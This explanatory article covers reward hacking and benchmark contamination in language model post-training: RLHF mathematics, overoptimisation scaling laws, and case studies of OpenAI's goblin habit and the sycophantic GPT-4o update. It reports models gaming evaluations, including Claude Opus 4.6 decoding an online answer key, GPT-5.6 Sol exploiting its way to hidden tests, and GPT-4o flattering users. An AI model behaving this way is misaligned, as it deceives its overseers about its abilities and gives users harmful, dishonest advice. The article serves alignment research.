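# Reward hacking and contaminated tests: how far reported gains in language model alignment can be trusted

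## What are reward hacking and test contamination?

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training finds a way to raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Test contamination occurs when test questions or answers, exact or reworded, appear in material that a model learned from or can look up during the test. Both make a language model look better than it is, but they have different causes, and a precaution against one may not prevent the other. These problems matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because much of the evidence of progress in alignment consists of scores that rose after training.

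### Training after pretraining

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, named Bush, gave the dates of the presidency and stopped.

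The training that separates those two models goes by the name of post-training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and their recipe had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
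2. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

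In the third step, researchers call the language model the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete answer.

The second step has to turn comparisons into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

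P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when one answer leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the predictions, and a reward of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other rewards.

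For each pair, the training algorithm computes the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person chose. It fits the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which is called the loss. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes dominate the early learning. The procedure takes no account of why people chose as they did, so any feature of the text that tends to accompany preferred answers can earn a higher score, even if it wasn't the reason for the preference.

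The third step usually maximises the reward minus a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. An answer that the policy gives half the time and the starting model gave once in 200 contributes a logarithm of 4.6 whenever it appears. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. At β = 0.1, that answer needs almost half a point of extra reward to offset it. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, but it does not make the reward more accurate.

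For some tasks, a fixed rule can replace the reward model. A program called a verifier applies the rule, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key or by running computer code against unit tests, which are small programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns. Training with these hard-coded rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates from the Tülu 3 work of 2024. Lambert describes a training cycle in which the model answers many questions several times each, the algorithm reinforces the correct answers, and the cycle repeats with the same questions, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. If a test question slips into the training set, the model therefore gets a great deal of practice on it.

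A learned reward can grade almost anything, including tone and tact, but it also gives confident scores to text unlike anything in its training data. A hard-coded reward is exact about what it checks and ignores everything else. Lambert considers hard-coded rewards less prone to exploitation, and notes that many teams training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), however, warns that a verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. These positions are compatible, because it is hard to get a wrong answer past such a verifier, but a correct answer may be only part of what the designers wanted.

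### Reward hacking

Training optimises a score, called the proxy reward, that stands in for the quality people care about, called the true reward. Usually nobody can compute the true reward, or the designers would have used it instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some everyday cases in which user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

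The classic example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play it for points. The program learned to steer the boat in a loop through three targets, which earned more than finishing the race. The points were the proxy reward, and racing well was the true reward. The program had not malfunctioned. It was a strong optimiser, and it found a way to earn more points without racing well.

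Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome has to be. Wang and colleagues, who build on a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, reserve the term for cases where optimisation raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Rogero counts any undesirable strategy that scores highly and is not the intended behaviour, which includes cases where the true reward merely fails to rise. The broader definition is more useful for judging reported gains, since a gain only in the proxy is misleading even if the true reward did not fall.

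A related term, overoptimisation, is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could track both rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

### Splits and contamination

A much older worry in machine learning is that a model may do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. The standard precaution is to divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the training split. Developers use the validation split (or development set) to make choices along the way, such as the value of β or when to stop training. They use the test split only for the final measurement. It must be separate from the validation split because choosing the run with the best validation score out of twenty partly selects for luck, which makes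 that score too high.

Contamination also depends on how the data is split. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set contributed to the validation or test sets. A random split would have put near-copies of the same user's requests in both the training and evaluation data.

A test is contaminated when this separation fails. According to Lambert, this happens most often because the programs that gather training text from the web also collect public pages containing benchmarks. Users also paste test questions into chatbots, and developers may later train on those conversations. A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Rogero recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key online and decoded it. Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination,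 because companies do not disclose which public benchmarks they tuned on and which they kept for testing. A benchmark score in a product announcement may therefore be a validation score.

Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions leaked into the training data, and a model can solve half of the questions it has never seen. It gets 40 of the 80 clean questions right. If it has memorized all 20 leaked answers, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Dropping the leaked questions restores the correct score, 40 out of 80, or 50%.

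More generally, if a is the model's accuracy on unseen questions and c is the leaked share of the test, a model with perfect recall scores

a + c × (1 − a).

Leaked test questions inflate the scores of weak models the most. If a fifth of the test has leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 30% gains 14 points, while one at 90% gains only 2.

Contamination can inflate or shrink a reported gain, depending on when the questions leaked. Suppose the model scored 50 before post-training, and post-training taught it nothing useful but exposed it to the 20 leaked questions for the first time. Its score rises to 60, and the whole gain is false. Suppose instead that the questions leaked during pretraining, and that post-training raised its true accuracy from 50% to 60%. The scores are then 60 before and 68 after, so a real gain of 10 points looks like 8.

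Hidden tests, which are extra checks on a task that the model cannot see while it works, are easy to confuse with a held-out test split, which is a set of separate tasks kept out of training. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list and shows three unit tests. A policy can pass by storing the three expected outputs and returning them. Hidden tests would expose this by trying the function on other lists. A held-out task would not expose it if the visible tests were again the only check. If that task asked for a function that reverses a string, the same policy would store three more outputs and pass again. Hidden tests, however, do not detect contamination, which a held-out split is meant to prevent. If a correct sorting function was in the training data, a model can pass every hidden test by reciting it.

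Hidden tests also work only if the model can't see them. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite, according to Rogero.

### Clean questions and independent scorers

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task, scored by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the model improves on the measure even for new examples, but the measure itself is wrong. Any evaluation therefore depends on two separate choices, which questions to ask and what to grade the answers with.

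| | Final scorer independent of the training reward | Final scorer the same as the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean test items** | Neither error survives by design. Chance and the scorer's own mistakes remain. | Reward hacking survives. An exploit that works on new prompts raises the test score. |
| **Leaked test items** | Contamination survives. Memory of the items raises the score. | Both survive, and the score does not separate them. |

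The combination most likely to mislead is clean test items scored by the training reward, because it looks like good practice. Suppose a verifier for multiple-choice questions accepts any answer that contains the correct letter, and a policy learns that writing all four letters always earns the reward. It then scores 100% on both the training questions and an unseen test split. A developer who compares the two scores finds no drop, which is usually a sign that a model has learned something general, but here the policy has learned a general way to satisfy the verifier.

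The same holds for a learned reward. The proxy reward R is the true reward T plus an error E, so the measured gain from training is the gain in T plus the gain in E. If R rises by one point on clean test prompts, T may have risen by one point while E stayed the same. Or T may have fallen by half a point while E rose by one and a half, because the policy learned a style that the reward model overrates. Using test prompts instead of training prompts changes which prompts are averaged, but it doesn't separate T from E. Separating them requires a second scorer with different errors.

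A clean split between training and test prompts can reveal some reward hacking, because some errors in a reward model belong to particular training prompts, for instance where a labeler clicked on the wrong answer. A policy that exploits those errors will score lower on new prompts. But this drop looks like ordinary overfitting, and its absence is not evidence against exploits that also work on new prompts.

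When test items have leaked but the scorer is independent, the effects of reward hacking and contamination can cancel out. If reward hacking makes the answers worse by ten points and memorized questions add ten, the score stays the same and the training appears harmless.

Ouyang and colleagues came close to a fully independent test. They took test prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, and people judged the outputs. The labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. However, these were largely the same people whose choices had shaped the reward model, so any preference peculiar to them could have affected both training and testing. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the result was not due to one group's quirks. The comparison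 would not reveal a weakness that most readers share, such as believing a false statement because it is well written.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, shows a weaker kind of independence. The researchers divided their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the policy against one and graded it with the other. The second model can catch errors specific to the first half, but it is likely to share any error that runs through all the data, since both halves came from the same collection effort. The crowdworkers' own ratings of the trained models did not match the reward models' predictions, so grading by people still added information. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, may also lack independence because, although it is a separate program, it may give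 high scores to the same kinds of output as the reward model.

The cleanest design measures the proxy reward and the gold score on the same prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 128 test prompts that did not overlap with training, drew 8,192 responses to each, and measured both the proxy reward and the score from the gold model that had supplied the preferences. Contamination therefore cannot explain a difference between the two gains.

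Studies that train with hard-coded rewards often use the same reward to score their final results, without anyone remarking on it. For example, GSM8K and MATH, two widely used collections of mathematics problems, each have a training part and a test part, and a team may match final answers both to train a model on the first and to score it on the second. This is a modest worry for problems with a single numerical answer, because it is hard to produce the right number for an unseen problem without solving it, even if the written working is unsound. It is a larger worry for code, where the reward may depend on a handful of unit tests and a wrong program can pass them all.

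## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a learned reward?

Training against a learned reward usually makes a model better at first and then worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used different KL penalties to train a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, then asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

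### The gold-model experiment

Measuring a curve like that takes a great many human comparisons, because each point is an average and neighbouring points differ by little. Gao and colleagues replaced the human contractors with their gold model, the reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work. For each pair of answers, the preferred one was always the one this model scored higher. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside a tenth for validation. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

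They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model's parameters alone: the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters. As a measure of how far either method had moved from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

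KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. This β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty constant also written β. Each experimental condition has its own α and β.

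Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n, as an illustration. The formula then gives these values:

| d | KL | Samples per prompt (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, and by d = 4 the selected answers are no better than a single random one. Choosing from six samples already gives three quarters of the maximum gain. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as samples are added, because d grows only with the square root of log n. Losing a quarter of the maximum gain would take 22,000 samples, and few developers would ever draw that many.

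Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows about in proportion to the steps, and a run that isn't stopped moves past the peak at a steady pace. Under the second formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

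The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6). When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10), the gold scores followed the formula's prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training, though the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

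### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore did little for the early gains, but it delayed the damage and made it more gradual.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not change the final gold score, but training it on four times as many different comparisons improved the score substantially.

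A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but in these experiments it worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one but the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

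They also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. When gold score was plotted against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher gold score.

### Why the true reward turns down

Optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point with a similar example, and cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

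Random noise in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall either. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above the mean on the proxy will then average one point above the mean on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is false, but the gold score still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think such noise explains part of the gap between the two scores, but that the downturn comes mostly from a second cause. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and patterns from the training data no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but stop being better beyond a length that no training example reached.

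How well a KL penalty limits this depends on how extreme the proxy's errors get. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 1,000 to one in a million of the starting model's answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.006. If the proxy instead gives a reward of a million to one answer in a trillion, a policy can get the same increase by giving such answers one time in a million, with a divergence of about 0.00001. Both policies otherwise match the starting model, so their true quality barely changes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whenever errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence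 and no real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that when extreme errors are rarer than that and are independent of true quality, a weak enough penalty allows arbitrarily large real gains. Their tests suggest that extreme errors are this rare in current reward models. They searched for token sequences that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Independence is harder to satisfy, and they say it seems to fail in practice.

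### Methods that train no reward model

Many developers skip the reward model altogether. The best-known way to do so is direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on a piece of algebra. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β), where β is again the penalty constant. Solving for the reward gives

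reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability),

plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself, and training on it makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. There is then no separate scorer to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found overoptimisation when they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 replaced the gold model as judge and compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence from the starting model grew, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell. Models with a weak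 penalty were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse over the rest of it. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly declined at all.

The reinforcement learning formula from the gold-model work fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d fitted them about as well as the formula did, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

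Length was an obvious possible cause, because preference data often favour longer answers and DPO amplifies that bias. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. This changed how the win rate depended on the divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the problem may even have become worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that these methods over-reward.

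Their explanation starts from the fact that any set of comparisons covers few of the possible answers. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers and two recorded judgments, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the reverse. A policy that gives each of those two answers half the time minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

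The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how often the policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred answer had little or no relation to the win rate.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not reduce the effect of extra preference data to a clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT published in September 2026, proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

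√min(log M, K).

While K is below log M, the gain grows with d = √K, much as in the early part of the older curves. Once K exceeds log M, the data limit the gain and further optimisation adds nothing.

In the proof's simplified setting, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of all answers is relevant. The starting model picks among the relevant answers without information about their rewards, so its expected reward is the average. The trained policy can use the M comparisons before it picks, and its gain has two separate upper limits.

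1. The first ceiling comes from the divergence. An inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ makes this bound as tight as possible, and it becomes σ√(2K).
2. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings only the average reward. At best, the policy finds the top answer among the 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and the exact bound here is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

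Both ceilings hold for any training method, with clean or noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes close to them. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. The policy draws about exp(K) of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked, which keeps its divergence within K. Because the comparisons cover only about √(2M) answers instead of 2M, the logarithm is about half as large, and for large M the policy comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. With noisy labels, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth.

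√log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would require about 130 billion comparisons.

In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the gold model judged them in 300 pairs per prompt, producing 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on growing portions of these data, applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on the separate test prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

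For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth with M. The result was similar when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the stored answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. When they added realistic noise that flipped a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95% or 96%.

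These results firmly rule out the two faster kinds of growth. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. Each fit also rests on ten proxies, and the number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two to 1,000. The curve could therefore partly reflect the variety of prompts, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less benefit.

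### When to stop

The law implies that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, the number of samples should therefore grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and 1% of them are relevant to a typical prompt, log(pM) is 4.6, and a KL budget of that size corresponds to about 270 samples.

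Nobody can measure p, and the theory does not fix the constants, so that figure gives only a rough scale. The law is more useful for adjusting a stopping point that already works. Ten times as much data justifies adding about 2.3 (the natural log of 10) to the KL budget, whereas multiplying the budget by ten would overshoot badly.

The law also doesn't account for the decline, because it describes the best that any policy can do. That best result levels off when the data run out, but policies trained against real proxies can go on to get worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case, using a model of selection close to this one. It shows that under natural conditions almost any objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids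 this and still produces valuable results.

Instead of stopping, developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect on the assumption that their formula's coefficients stay the same from round to round. Splitting a distance d into k rounds would then add βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, while going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

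Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller policy and proxy models. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and decreased most when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round. For most variants the gains tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. This agrees with the predicted slowdown, but the rounds also added data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from the benefit of having more of them.

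### Can a gold model stand in for people?

All of these curves except the first use another model to measure quality. The gold model learned from human judgments and has errors of its own, so a high gold score could itself result from reward hacking. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since they measured the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic judges because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that researchers choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences too complex for any reward model to capture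 fully. This reproduces the difference in complexity, but the gold model still only approximates human preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artefact of the method. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) also found it in *AlpacaFarm*, where they ran the same comparison with three kinds of judge. When crowdworkers supplied both the training comparisons and the evaluation, the win rate rose and then fell. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, reproduced the pattern. When a single GPT-4 prompt filled both roles, the win rate did not decline, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results.

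That GPT-4 judge agreed with the crowdworkers almost as often as they agreed with each other, 65% of the time against 66%, so human-level agreement doesn't guarantee a realistic curve. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the judge was too consistent, whereas people contradict each other and themselves, which makes the reward model worse. Inconsistency can't be the only cause of a decline, since the original gold model was perfectly consistent and its curves still turned down. Those experiments used proxies much smaller than their gold model, which may have been enough to cause the decline.

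The most recent study of this kind is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026). They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit votes for short stories, used its labels to train smaller judges, and used those judges to train story-writing policies. The policies' gold ratings typically peaked and then declined. In one run the rating fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained for equally long with an untrained judge. They acknowledge that the gold score proves little. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but those stories are quite unlike what an optimised policy writes. In one setting, few readers would consider the policy's highest-rated stage its best, because 94% of the outputs began with the same line.

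Accuracy on fixed examples was also a poor guide to how good a policy the smaller judges would train. One judge that matched the gold model's choices 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that matched 82.3%, even when the gold model rated the policies. Raychev and colleagues also had a different, larger model compare policies from two methods of training a judge. The gold model clearly favoured one method, but the larger model chose the same method in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

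Errors that the proxy and the gold model share do not appear in these curves, because exploiting them raises both scores. People's ratings of the outputs would therefore probably start to fall before the gold model's score does, so the gold model's peak is better treated as the latest sensible stopping point than as the best one. The problem should be greatest when the two models are most alike. Raychev and colleagues built the gold model, judges and policies all from Qwen3, whereas Aouad and colleagues paired a gold model from the Llama family with Qwen3 proxies. In both studies, however, the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

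Such tests need not be very expensive if researchers first use a gold model to narrow down which stages of training to examine. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, so at that price evaluating ten checkpoints from a single run would cost under $2,500.

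## What do the outputs of an exploited reward model look like?

Developers have described how the text in real products changed when a policy exploited its reward, and researchers have reproduced several of these changes under controlled conditions. The curves from gold-model experiments don't show such changes because they are averages over many answers.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the models behind ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which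 did not look especially alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, which a second analysis found was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of this, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. But the habit had also grown from release to release, so the team suspected the training.

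OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine how reward signals had scored answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that did not. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins anyway. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, as it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not give the size of the advantage, but even a small one can make such answers more common if it recurs over many training steps.

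Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Even so, as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a habit to the setting that earned the reward. OpenAI also describes a loop that can carry a habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
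2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

Once the word is in the fine-tuning examples, a model can learn it without being trained on the original reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence implicating the Nerdy reward, because OpenAI reports no training run without these words in the data that would show how much they contributed.

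OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, that told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction.

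On a held-out test split graded by the Nerdy reward, the goblins would have counted as an improvement.

### A flattering update

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 did more harm. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Sycophancy is the usual name for this tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had changed the system prompt by Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

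The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

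A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main reward subtracts one point for a flattering answer and the feedback signal adds two. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the feedback signal has 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so the contribution of each change is uncertain.

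The update's offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company released the update because users in the trial liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

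The A/B test involved real people and new conversations, but its scoring was not independent of the reward. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would be expected to do well in such a trial. The expert testers applied a different standard, and theirs is the only warning that OpenAI reports. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

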